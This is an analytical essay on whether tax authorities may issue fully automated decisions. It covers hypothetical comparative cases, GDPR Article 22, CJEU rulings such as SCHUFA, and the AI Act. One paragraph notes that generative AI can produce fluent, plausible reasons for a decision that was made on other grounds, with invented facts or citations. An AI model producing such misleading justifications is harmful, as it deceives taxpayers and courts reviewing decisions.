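# Whether Tax Decisions Can Be Fully Automated or Must Stay with Human Officials

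## What an automated tax decision is, and what good administration and proportionality require

An automated tax decision, in the strict sense, is a decision with legal effect that a tax authority issues without an official examining the individual case. It may fix how much a person or company owes (an assessment), impose a penalty, refuse a refund or start the collection of a debt. Scholars often use the term more broadly. Hofmann (2023) includes procedures that software carries out only in part, and Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, include software that only produces information for a person to use in making a decision. The strict sense is more useful for asking what officials must do themselves. The broader uses also cover decision support, in which software selects, calculates, summarises or drafts, and an official decides.

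Tax authorities do both, increasingly with artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* (2026), a comparison of the 27 member states, cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that about a tenth of tax administrations had AI tools a decade ago and nearly 70% had them in 2023. But most EU countries are still running experiments and pilots, so the higher figure presumably includes many trials.

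Lawyers and tax officials disagree about how far tax decisions may be automated. Some hold that a fully automated decision can be legitimate if the law allows it, the facts behind it are reliable and the taxpayer can contest the result. Others hold that software may only assist an official, who checks its output against the facts and then decides. In this debate, "legitimate" can mean either that a decision is lawful and justifiable or that the people subject to it accept it, and a decision may meet only one of these standards.

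### The case of Mrs Lupin

In 2026 the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published a comparison of automated decisions in eleven legal systems, based on seven hypothetical cases. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) describes the method in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*. Each national contributor uses statutes, case law and administrative practice to work out how their country's courts and authorities would resolve the same facts.

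The tax case in De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* concerns a Mrs Lupin. The tax authority sends her a demand for additional tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud. Both are based on the Income Variations Targeting System, a data-mining program that searches historical data held by public bodies for signs of fraud. Yet her income and tax for 2022 were identical to those for 2021, and the authority cannot explain why the program selected her.

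*An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) examines a tax demand under eleven legal systems, with Zußner answering for Austria and Wang for China. Nearly all the contributors expect that the demand would not stand, but on different grounds. In Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, the main defect is the missing reasons. Gordon Anthony, for the United Kingdom, cites the courts' standard that reasons be "proper, adequate and intelligible". A German tax court would order the authority to break down its calculation, then investigate the facts and set the correct amount itself, while a German criminal court hearing the fraud charge would give the program's signal no weight as evidence. A French court would also quash the demand, although the taxpayer, Mrs Lupin, would not see the program's source code because French law protects the secrecy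 of anti-fraud investigations. Xixin Wang reaches the Chinese answer partly by analogy with traffic cameras, whose recordings an agency must review before it fines a driver. The EU itself levies no taxes, so Leonardo Parona moves the case to financial supervision. He expects the EU's court to quash the decision for lack of human intervention if no official took part, and for lack of reasons if one did.

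The American contributors, Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman, answer differently. They think a court might examine Mrs Lupin's tax afresh but is unlikely to. Her remedy would be to appeal within the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, to a human decision-maker, who would have to explain the decision or quash it. They do not mention the United States Tax Court, which can redetermine a federal tax deficiency before the taxpayer pays, so they probably understate what a court would do. For state and local taxes, they cite Nassau County in New York, which used an algorithm to reassess property tax. Owners whose property had fallen in value saw no reduction in their bills, and a state court let their suit go ahead as a class action.

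These are scholars' predictions, on facts that heavily favour the taxpayer. Even if Mrs Lupin won, the dispute might not be over. A Dutch court could let the authority repair its reasoning while the appeal is pending, and a British court would send the matter back for a new decision. An authority with real evidence against her could therefore issue the demand again, with reasons.

Suppose the tax authority explained its demand and the figures were right, but no official had looked at the taxpayer's file. The questionnaire did not include this case, but the Italian, Chinese and EU answers imply that she could still object to the absence of a human. The German and Austrian answers contain no such objection; what matters in them is whether the facts and the amount are correct. Few people anywhere defend unexplained demands, so the remaining dispute is about decisions that are correct and explained.

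### What software can do at each stage of a tax procedure

A tax decision comes at the end of a procedure, and an authority can automate some steps of it and leave others to officials.

The procedure normally starts with a return, in which the taxpayer declares income and deductions. Employers, banks and public agencies already hold much of this information, so software can collect it and fill in the return or make it unnecessary. According to the OECD's *Tax Administration 3.0* (2025), most individuals in Singapore have a "no-filing service", in which the tax authority computes their bill from data that others have sent in on wages, donations, dependants and pension contributions.

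The authority then selects returns for checking, since it cannot audit everyone. Owens, Stern and colleagues report in *AI Governance and Taxpayers' Rights in a Digital Age* that, according to an OECD survey, about 95% of tax administrations apply data science and analytical tools to electronic data from third parties. A program typically gives each return a risk score, which estimates how likely the return is to be wrong. Being selected does not change what a taxpayer owes, but the audit can be a large and pointless burden. In 2016 and 2017 the Bulgarian revenue agency audited about 15,000 returns a month that it had classed as high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* describes a later AI model which suggested that perhaps 500 of them, and in some months as few as 100, were high-risk. If the model is right, at least 29 in 30 of these audits were of returns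 that should not have been classed as high-risk.

The next step is fact-finding, in which software compares the return with bank data or a customer's invoices, detects differences, and can send the taxpayer a question. It is much less able to determine which figure is wrong, and it cannot discover a fact that no record contains, such as a cash loan from a sister. Someone has to ask about such facts and judge whether the answer is credible.

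In the assessment, the authority applies the law to the facts. When a statute fixes rates and thresholds, this is arithmetic, which software does better than people. Arithmetic is not enough when the result depends on whether an expense was reasonable, or when the statute gives the official discretion to choose among lawful outcomes after weighing the circumstances.

A penalty may also raise the question of fault. A surcharge for late filing depends only on two dates, but a penalty for fraud requires proof of what the person knew and intended. For this reason, Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, the German contributors to the Lupin case, split the matter in two and apply the presumption of innocence only to the fraud charge.

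Collection is easy to automate because software can send reminders, set a refund off against an old debt, or order a bank to pay over a taxpayer's balance. It is also the stage at which mistakes start to harm taxpayers. Deciding whether to give someone more time to pay requires looking at that person's circumstances, unless the law has reduced the question to a formula.

Finally, the taxpayer may file an objection, which asks the authority to reconsider its own decision. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, a taxpayer must do this before going to court, according to De Bellis, whereas Austria offers Mrs Lupin no review by the tax authority. Software can register and sort objections and correct obvious mistakes, such as a wage entered twice. Louise Verboeket and Jacobine van den Brink, the Dutch contributors to the Lupin case, also value objections because they are often the earliest sign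 of a fault in a system that issues decisions in bulk.

An error early in this chain affects every later step. A wrong wage figure in a prefilled return can lead to a wrong assessment, then a late-payment penalty, then a seized bank balance, without anyone making another mistake. Cobbe and colleagues therefore argue that reviewers should examine the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions, and that organisations must keep the records needed to do this at each stage. An official's signature on the final document is weak evidence of human review if the official could not see the earlier steps.

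### Rules, learned models and generated text

The kind of software determines what a tax authority can safely automate. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, so the same facts always give the same result. Payroll software that deducts income tax is a common example. Tax administrations would like more of the law written as rules that software can apply. A presentation published by BRITACOM, a tax cooperation body linked to China's Belt and Road Initiative, lists "Rule as Code" among the 2025 projects of the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration, where the heads of tax authorities meet.

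Such a system is easy to explain in principle, because each step corresponds to a written rule. But if a programmer misreads a provision, the system will get every case wrong, not just the cases one official would have handled. Writing the code also involves choices. If a statute speaks of a "reasonable excuse" for lateness and the programmer turns this into a list of five accepted excuses, the judgement is made when the system is designed rather than in each case. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, calls this the anticipation of discretion and sees it as a problem for accountability and democratic control, since the people who make the choice are remote from both the legislature and the taxpayer.

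Developers train a machine-learned model, by contrast, on thousands of old returns that the tax authority has already audited. The program adjusts its internal weights until its output separates wrong returns from correct ones as well as possible. It then gives each new return a score, such as 0.8. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of returns with that score will turn out to be wrong. The score therefore describes a group of returns and does not establish what the particular taxpayer earned.

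The difference between choosing whom to check and issuing a tax demand matters even when a model is good. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* describes research that applied neural networks, a type of learned model, to Spanish income tax fraud and reported an effectiveness of about 84%. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model correctly classifies 84% of fraudulent returns and 84% of honest ones, and that 5% of returns are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 returns, it would flag 420 of the 500 fraudulent ones and 1,520 of the 9,500 honest ones. The flags would help officials choose whom to check, because 22% of the flagged returns would be fraudulent, compared with 5% in a random draw. But they would be a very poor basis for a demand, because 78% of the flagged taxpayers would be honest.

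Learned models can also be hard to explain. Cobbe and colleagues separate several causes that people often lump together as the "black box". A company may conceal its model for commercial reasons. People without technical training may not understand the material, or the model's mathematics may not correspond to any human line of reasoning. Sometimes the organisation never thought to record how it built and used the system. Better record-keeping would fix this last problem.

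Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, using patterns from a very large body of writing. A tax authority can use it to answer questions, summarise a file or draft a letter. It can also produce a fluent explanation for almost any decision, even one made on other grounds, and the fluency is no evidence that the stated facts are true or that the cited rulings exist. This is dangerous because the authority has a duty to give reasons for its decisions. That duty is already hard to fulfil when the authority relies on a learned model, and generated text makes it easy to appear to have fulfilled it.

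Real systems combine these. A learned model may select the return, a rule-based system may calculate the tax, and a language model may draft the letter. An official may check the work at one point or not at all. In the literature on fundamental rights, *When is a decision automated* similarly observes that systems in public use mostly assist, inform and support decision-makers, in many ways. Ferrari Zumbini therefore proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid, instead of using the older division between acts that the law fully determines and acts that involve discretion.

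### The duties of good administration

Good administration is the set of duties an authority owes a person while it prepares a decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists such duties for the EU's own institutions, and national laws impose similar ones on tax authorities. The Charter matters increasingly in tax. On 16 July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Charter applies to value added tax (VAT), as Deloitte's *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applicable to VAT matters* (2026) reports.

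The tax authority must establish the facts, and it may not treat a gap in its own data as a fact about the taxpayer. In an Italian VAT refund case, the authority could not open an applicant's file and proceeded as if no application existed. The Court of Justice held that it should have treated the application as submitted and asked for an undamaged file, according to Forvis Mazars' *ECJ on technical errors in the input VAT refund procedure*. Software can meet that duty without a human by detecting a corrupt file and requesting another, provided that somebody anticipated the problem.

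The tax authority must hear a person before it takes a decision against them. In France, the authority should have sent Mrs Lupin a proposed correction and let her comment before any dispute reached a court. Software can send the proposal and wait thirty days, but reading the reply is harder. If she answers in her own words that the program has confused her with someone else, she has been heard only if someone or something that can understand her reply can also change the outcome.

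Access to the file lets a taxpayer see what the authority holds against her. For an automated decision, the file should include the data used in the calculation, since errors in that data are the ones she is best placed to spot. Few taxpayers could read the source code, and Ferrari Zumbini warns that full disclosure may overwhelm people with technical material, so a clear explanation of how the system reached its result serves them better. In fraud cases, the authority also has a good reason to keep its selection method secret, because people who know the indicators can adapt to them. That reason hardly justifies withholding the evidence on which a demand rests.

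The duty to give reasons requires the authority to state the facts and the law well enough for the person to contest the decision and for a court to review it. "The system classified your return as high-risk" is too vague for either purpose. "Your employer reported wages of 41,000 euros and you declared 31,000" is specific enough, whether or not an official wrote it. De Bellis observes that explanations of automated decisions tend to come later, in the objection procedure, where a human controller explains or corrects what the computer produced. The taxpayer then has to decide whether to object without knowing the reasons.

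Automation best serves the duties to be impartial and to decide within a reasonable time. Software cannot be bribed, its decisions do not vary with mood or fatigue, and it can issue a refund within hours. But a machine-learning model may reproduce the prejudices in its training data, and a fast initial decision is of little benefit if objections then wait a year for the few officials who remain.

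Røhl (2022), in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration*, studied this mixture in Denmark through interviews with 43 policymakers and practitioners and cases from four policy areas. The dissertation divides good administration into nine values, including carefulness, fairness, responsiveness and transparency, and finds that automation tends to support and undermine them at the same time. The damage usually occurs without any deliberate action, unlike most of the benefits. This evidence comes from one highly digital country and is not specific to tax, but it is a reason not to expect good software alone to produce good administration.

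### Proportionality in two invented cases

A measure must pass three tests to be proportionate. It must be suitable, meaning able to advance a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve that aim as well. And it must not be excessive for the person affected, even if it passes the other two tests.

Software could impose a penalty of 40 euros on everyone who files a return after the deadline. The penalty is suitable because a small, certain charge encourages people to file on time. It also seems necessary, since a reminder would be milder but would probably work less well alone, and the authority could still send one first. For most people, 40 euros is not excessive. The decision depends only on two dates, both of which the software has, so an official would have nothing to weigh. Having an official spend half an hour on each case could easily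 cost the state more than the penalty brings in.

Even so, the rule will penalise somebody who was in hospital and somebody who tried to file on the day the authority's website was down. The authority can use its own records of the outage to exempt people affected by it automatically. It can deal with the hospital cases through a simple objection, and having to write a short letter over 40 euros is a tolerable burden. If the penalty recurs each month and software deducts it from the income of a person living on benefits, the third test must be applied again.

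For example, software might compare a restaurant owner's purchases and bank deposits with those of similar businesses and estimate that she failed to declare 30,000 euros of income. At an assumed tax rate of 30%, she would owe 9,000 euros in tax plus a penalty of half that amount, and a demand for 13,500 euros would go out the same night.

An estimate is suitable for collecting the right tax only if it follows her actual income, and this one may not, because similar restaurants may have better locations and the deposits may include an inheritance. The demand fails more clearly on necessity, because the authority could have taken the milder step of asking her about the deposits first. The result is also likely to be excessive, because she must prove that she did not earn something, perhaps while the authority is already collecting the tax. IBFD (2026), a tax research institute, lists as a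 best practice in its report on taxpayers' rights that an appeal should not impose an excessive or impossible burden of evidence on the taxpayer.

The authority could fix part of the problem by programming its system to ask the taxpayer first, show her the deposits in question and hold back collection until she has answered. It would still have to decide whether to believe her answer that the 12,000 euros in March came from an aunt's estate, and the argument for using an official is strongest for that decision.

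The size of a penalty matters whether an official or a program imposes it. IBFD reports that the Court of Justice ruled against national legislation that prescribed a high penalty and did not let the court hearing the challenge impose a lower or milder one. The Court also objected to fining a trader for failing to issue cash register receipts when the authority had already sealed the business premises for the same offence. A program that issues fines therefore has to take account of measures other departments have already taken against the same person, and an authority cannot ensure this if its databases are not connected.

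### The argument for full automation

Supporters of automation point out that two taxpayers with the same facts may get different results because their files went to different offices, or because one official was tired or strict. Rule-based software removes such differences, which makes decisions fairer as well as more efficient, since tax law aims to treat equal incomes equally. Ferrari Zumbini notes that public authorities regard AI as a key factor in good administration for this reason, and because it can handle large numbers of decisions quickly. Fewer personal contacts also mean fewer opportunities for corruption, which the tax scholars Rita de la Feria and Amparo Grau Ruiz count among the forces behind automation. Officials who no longer have to confirm calculations that were never in doubt also have more time for files like the restaurant owner's.

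The most ambitious programme in this direction comes from the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration. The discussion paper *Tax Administration 3.0* (OECD, 2020) set out a vision of taxation as a seamless and frictionless process. The heads of the tax authorities of Australia, Finland, Kenya, Norway, Russia, Singapore and Spain put their names to it. The paper proposes moving taxation into the "natural systems" that people already use to run a business, pay wages or receive money. Tax authorities now depend on taxpayers to extract, check and report their own data after the event. Under the proposal, the software that carries out a transaction would also calculate the tax on it, and possibly pay it.

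Withholding tax on wages already works this way in many countries, and the OECD uses it as its main evidence. In the United Kingdom, the tax gap, the difference between the tax due and the tax paid, is under 1% for wages taxed through payroll, compared with 15% for the self-reported income of small and medium-sized businesses. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because payroll tax relies on an employer, who has little to gain from lying, to report the wage and withhold the tax. A café's cash takings have no such third party to report them, and software cannot provide one.

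The same report suggests that the forum's 54 members could collect a further 274 to 685 billion euros a year if the gap across them fell from 5–10% to 2–4%. By the report's own percentages, however, a fall from 5% to 2% would yield 411 billion and a fall from 10% to 4% would yield 822 billion, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

The OECD argues for reducing the number of disputed cases by getting the facts right at the source, not for having software decide them. This is the strongest case for full automation, because most wage earners have simple tax affairs and gain nothing from an official's attention. But it depends heavily on the facts being reliable.

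### The argument for software as support only

Bernardo Mesquita, of the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, takes the opposite view. In *The challenges of implementing AI-based solutions in tax authorities' decision-making processes*, he calls for a ban on fully automated binding tax rulings and for human intervention at every pivotal stage. The article is sponsored content from a firm with an interest in tax disputes, but academics hold this position too. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* concludes that AI should inform human experts, who should make the final decisions. EU data-protection law and the EU's AI Act also limit decisions made without a human. Della Cananea (2026), comparing legal systems inside and outside the EU, counts human supervision among the constraints they share, though supervising a system is a weaker requirement than deciding each case.

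One argument for this view is that seemingly complete data may be wrong, and a program will accept a wrong record if it is in the right format. An experienced official who sees a pensioner with the turnover of a haulage company will suspect a mistyped number. Unusual cases are also a problem, because people who write rules in advance can provide only for situations they think of, and a learned model performs worst on people who resemble few others in its data. Even if only one return in a thousand is unusual, a country with 20 million returns will have 20,000 such cases.

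Answerability is harder to define. Mesquita asks whether the algorithm's designer, the authority that uses it, or the algorithm itself should be legally responsible for a wrong decision. This causes no difficulty in the Lupin answers, because the claim is always against the authority. The better argument is moral and practical. A person who faces a demand for 13,500 euros can reasonably expect that somebody with the power to drop it has looked at it and is prepared to defend it. Owens and colleagues add a constitutional concern: the power to levy tax traditionally comes from the legislature, and decisions that the authority itself struggles to explain are hard for taxpayers to scrutinise or appeal. For the near term, they propose soft law, with checklists that tax administrations would adopt for the trustworthy use of AI, and they do not ask for an official in every case.

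Supporters of full automation want an official to review a decision if the taxpayer objects, while opponents want an official to review every decision before it is issued. Suppose an authority issues a million automated assessments and 2% are wrong. If a quarter of the 20,000 people affected object, 15,000 wrong assessments stand, and the people least likely to object are those who find official letters hardest to deal with. Officials who reviewed all million assessments beforehand might catch many of these errors. But they would be looking for one wrong file in fifty, under time pressure, with a finished answer on the screen, and people working this way tend to accept the answer they are shown. Having officials in the process did not stop the Netherlands from wrongly reclaiming childcare benefits from thousands of families.

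## European Union law on decisions taken without a human

The main EU rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in all member states since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A tax authority can realistically rely only on authorisation by law, because it has no contract with taxpayers and someone who owes tax is hardly free to refuse consent.

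In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The wording alone leaves unclear whether the article is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. Peeters (2024), in *European Law Restrictions on Tax Authorities' Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also read it as a prohibition. The difference matters a great deal in tax, where an authority may issue millions of assessments and hear back about very few. Under this reading, a tax authority without an authorising law breaches the GDPR with every fully automated assessment of an individual, including correct ones that nobody disputes.

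### What Article 22 covers

The EU's data protection authorities interpreted the word "solely" in joint guidelines, first adopted in 2017. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's output. That person must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A tax official who opens a file, compares the return with the bank data and can set a different amount meets this standard. If the official instead releases 5,000 assessments with one click, all of them remain solely automated. Many real arrangements fall between these two examples. If officials have three minutes for each file and need a supervisor's approval to depart from the proposed figure, a court could well treat their decisions as automated.

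The type of software does not affect whether processing is automated. A forty-year-old program that multiplies income by a tax rate processes data automatically, just as a neural network does.

An assessment has a legal effect because it creates a debt. A penalty, the refusal of a refund and an order to a bank to pay over a taxpayer's balance also have legal effects, but a reminder letter does not. Article 22 also covers a refund paid in full, because the effect does not have to be bad for the person.

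The phrase "similarly significant" matters mostly at the earlier stages of a tax procedure. Under the guidelines, whether a decision meets this standard depends on whether it seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. A letter asking for one missing receipt clearly does not qualify. A full audit that occupies a self-employed person for months might, though the guidelines do not discuss audits.

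Article 22(4) also bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Tax returns that claim medical costs, church contributions or union dues contain such data. A country must therefore meet this stricter test to have software assess these returns, or leave them to officials.

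The GDPR protects only natural persons, so Article 22 applies when software refuses a VAT refund to a self-employed plumber but not when it refuses the same refund to a limited company. This distinction makes sense in a data protection law, but less sense as a rule about how a tax authority should decide, since a family business needs a correct decision just as much after it incorporates.

### How national law can authorise automated decisions

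Article 22(2)(b) requires a law that both authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, lists the monitoring and prevention of tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. Germany and Finland have both passed statutes that allow such decisions, with different limits.

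It is less clear which safeguards the law must contain. Article 22(3) guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but only for decisions based on contract or consent. Read literally, it would let a legislature choose other safeguards for tax decisions and omit the right to human intervention. Recital 71, however, includes human intervention among the safeguards that should exist "in any case". The Court followed the recital in SCHUFA, stating that an authorising law must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. The law must also require the organisation to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. The outcome in SCHUFA did not depend on this passage, so a later judgment may refine it, but a legislature that ignored it would take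 a considerable risk.

The human intervention required by Article 22(3) can probably come after the decision. People have a right to "obtain" it, which suggests that they must ask, and they can contest a decision only once it has been made. An ordinary objection should therefore be enough if an official reads it and can change the result. But if software also decides the objection, a later appeal to a judge would not meet the requirement, because the article refers to human intervention by the organisation that made the decision.

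Under the GDPR, a law that obliges or empowers a public authority to process personal data must also be proportionate to a legitimate aim. A statute that lets software impose a 40-euro penalty for late filing would be much easier to defend on this ground than one that lets software estimate a restaurant owner's undeclared income.

Tombal, Willem and De Terwangne (2022) conclude in *Legal framework for the use of artificial intelligence and automated decision-making* that a tax authority must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using automated processing to detect tax fraud. The assessment must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing, the risks to people and the measures to reduce those risks. If serious risks remain, the authority must consult the data protection regulator, which can ban the system temporarily or permanently. This is one of the few points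 at which someone outside the tax authority can stop a bad system before it issues any decisions.

A separate directive covers criminal investigations. It prohibits fully automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least human intervention. In criminal tax fraud cases, the directive itself therefore contains the safeguard that the Court had to read into Article 22(2)(b).

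### When a risk score is itself a decision

SCHUFA (C-634/21) concerned a German credit reference company that uses statistical methods to score how likely a person is to repay a loan, and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman whom the judgment calls OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it did not make decisions, because the lenders decided whether to grant loans.

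The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand, while SCHUFA, which did understand it, would not have to explain it.

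Suppose a tax authority's software gives every self-employed trader's VAT refund claim a risk score, and an official then decides whether to pay. If officials withhold nearly every refund with a score above 0.8 without looking further, the score itself probably counts as the decision. The authority then needs a law that authorises the automated decision, even though an official's name is on the letter. If officials ask for the invoices first and pay the claims they find sound, the score only determines which claims they examine.

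Tax cases usually differ from SCHUFA because the tax authority both calculates the score and takes the decision. A taxpayer can therefore direct all questions to one body, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. But the authority could evade Article 22 just as easily by adding an official who always agrees with the score, so the Court's reasoning should still apply.

SCHUFA gives no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. How often officials agree with the software is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Officials who accept 98% of its proposals may be approving them without checking, or they may have checked each one and found the software accurate. To tell which, a court would need to know what the officials could see, how long they spent on each file and what happened when the software was wrong.

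The ruling affects audit selection less than it might seem. A score may well determine who is audited, but Article 22 applies only if the audit itself has a legal or similarly significant effect. If the auditing official then establishes the facts independently, the assessment does not draw strongly on the score.

### What explanation the taxpayer can demand

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this phrase means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough, and she wanted to know why.

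The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

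A tax authority could meet this standard with a sentence such as "The system withheld your refund because your declared purchases were four times your sales; it would have paid the refund if they had been less than twice your sales." A rule-based system can produce this explanation directly from its rules. For a learned model with hundreds of inputs, the authority would have to calculate which changes would have reversed the result. Many different sets of changes may do so, and some would be useless to the taxpayer because they involve things the taxpayer cannot change, such as age.

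Dun & Bradstreet Austria also limits secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that national law cannot settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance for every case. The company must submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Tax authorities that look for fraud have a stronger reason for secrecy than a credit agency. Article 23 of the GDPR also lets a law restrict people's data rights to protect a state's interests in taxation, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right. A blanket exemption for every model that a tax authority uses would be hard to reconcile with either the ruling or Article 23. In the French answer to the Lupin case, the taxpayer does not see the source code. Dun & Bradstreet Austria would not help her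 obtain the code, but it supports her claim to an explanation of how the program used her data.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that Article 22 covers. An authority that meaningfully involves an official in the decision may therefore owe the taxpayer less information about the algorithm than one that decides by software alone. When software only supports an official's decision, the taxpayer must rely mainly on the general duty to give reasons.

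### Rights of defence in VAT cases

Article 41 of the Charter covers only the EU's own institutions, but the Court treats similar duties of good administration as general principles of EU law, which bind national authorities whenever they apply EU law. In the Sopropé case of 2008, about customs duties on imported shoes, it held that an authority must hear a trader before issuing a demand, even if the relevant EU legislation does not mention a hearing. Article 47 of the Charter, on the right to an effective remedy, binds national authorities directly when they apply EU law. A court cannot provide such a remedy if neither it nor the taxpayer knows what the decision is based on.

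VAT and customs duties are mostly EU law, so these rights apply to them. Income tax is mostly national law, and there a taxpayer usually depends on national rules of good administration. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to personal data whatever the tax. The protection therefore depends on who the taxpayer is as well as on the tax:

| Fully automated decision | Article 22 GDPR | EU rights of defence |
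|---|---|---|
| VAT demand to a self-employed trader | Applies | Apply |
| VAT demand to a company | Does not apply | Apply |
| Income tax assessment of an individual | Applies | Usually do not apply, except to the data processing |
| Corporation tax assessment of a company | Does not apply | Usually do not apply |

Glencore (C-189/18), decided in October 2019, is the most useful of the VAT rulings for automated decisions, although it did not involve an algorithm. The Hungarian tax authority refused to let Glencore Agriculture Hungary, a crop trader, deduct VAT on its purchases because, it said, the company knew or should have known that its suppliers were committing fraud. The authority relied on findings from earlier proceedings against the suppliers, in which Glencore had taken no part, and considered itself bound by those findings. Glencore complained that it had not had access to all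 the evidence.

The Court allowed the authority to rely on the earlier findings, but only under strict conditions. The authority must disclose the evidence it intends to base its decision on. It must also give access, on request, to other material that could help the defence, unless a public interest such as confidentiality justifies a restriction. A summary the authority has compiled by its own criteria is not enough. The court hearing the taxpayer's challenge must be able to check how the authority obtained the evidence and whether the findings against the suppliers were sound.

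A fraud model that links a trader to suspicious suppliers creates much the same problem. The authority treats a finding as established even though the trader had no part in making it and cannot examine it. Under Glencore, the authority would have to disclose the invoices, payments and other records behind the link. It is less certain whether it would also have to disclose the model. That probably depends on whether the model only led officials to the records or is itself part of the evidence.

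An authority does not always have to hear the taxpayer before it decides. In Kamino (C-129/13), a Dutch customs case from 2014, the Court accepted a hearing at the objection stage, provided that national law allowed the trader to have the demand suspended in the meantime. It added that the lack of a hearing leads to annulment only if a hearing could have changed the outcome. Software can therefore issue a demand before an official hears the taxpayer. But automatic collection can make an otherwise acceptable procedure unlawful if the taxpayer has no real chance to stop the collection.

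The Court has been more sceptical of machine learning. In a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19), it excluded self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human review. It reasoned in part that people might be unable to challenge a result if nobody could establish why the program had produced it. The directive in that case required fixed criteria and human review of every match, so the ruling does not directly govern tax. But the same concern about remedies would arise if a tax authority based demands on such a system's output.

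### Why the AI Act leaves out most tax systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds few rules on tax algorithms. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Act does not cover many of the programs that calculate tax. Most of its duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and assessing taxes is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

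Explanations of this result often cite two other provisions. One is recital 59 of the AI Act, which excludes AI systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities only from the high-risk category for law enforcement. Owens and colleagues describe it too broadly when they write that the Act says tax authorities' systems should not count as high-risk. An AI system that helps a tax authority investigate crimes could still be high-risk.

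The other provision is an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Leonardo Parona, who covers the EU in Zußner and Wang, relies on this exception to conclude that the program that selected Mrs Lupin is not high-risk. He places the exception in point 5(d) of Annex III, but it is in point 5(b), which covers the assessment of people's creditworthiness, and it applies only to that category. His conclusion is still right for an ordinary tax demand, because no category in the annex includes one.

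Some tax authorities also pay benefits, which can bring their AI systems into the high-risk category. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, including whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A tax office that used a machine-learning model to reclaim childcare support could therefore be operating a high-risk system. A model that checked income tax returns would not be high-risk, even though a wrong demand for 10,000 euros would do a family the same damage in either case.

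The rules for high-risk systems do not apply to an ordinary system for assessing tax. They require a high-risk system's developer to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, make it record its operation and design it so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A public authority that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even when an official decides, so it would have filled the gap that the GDPR leaves for decision support.

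A few of the Act's rules do apply to tax authorities. The authorities may not use AI for social scoring as Article 5 defines it, or to predict from profiling alone whether a person will commit a crime. A chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions must make clear that it is not a person, unless that is obvious. These rules hardly affect who decides an assessment.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. It consists of two bills, one for the AI Act and one for the GDPR and other data laws. By early December 2026 only the AI bill had become law.

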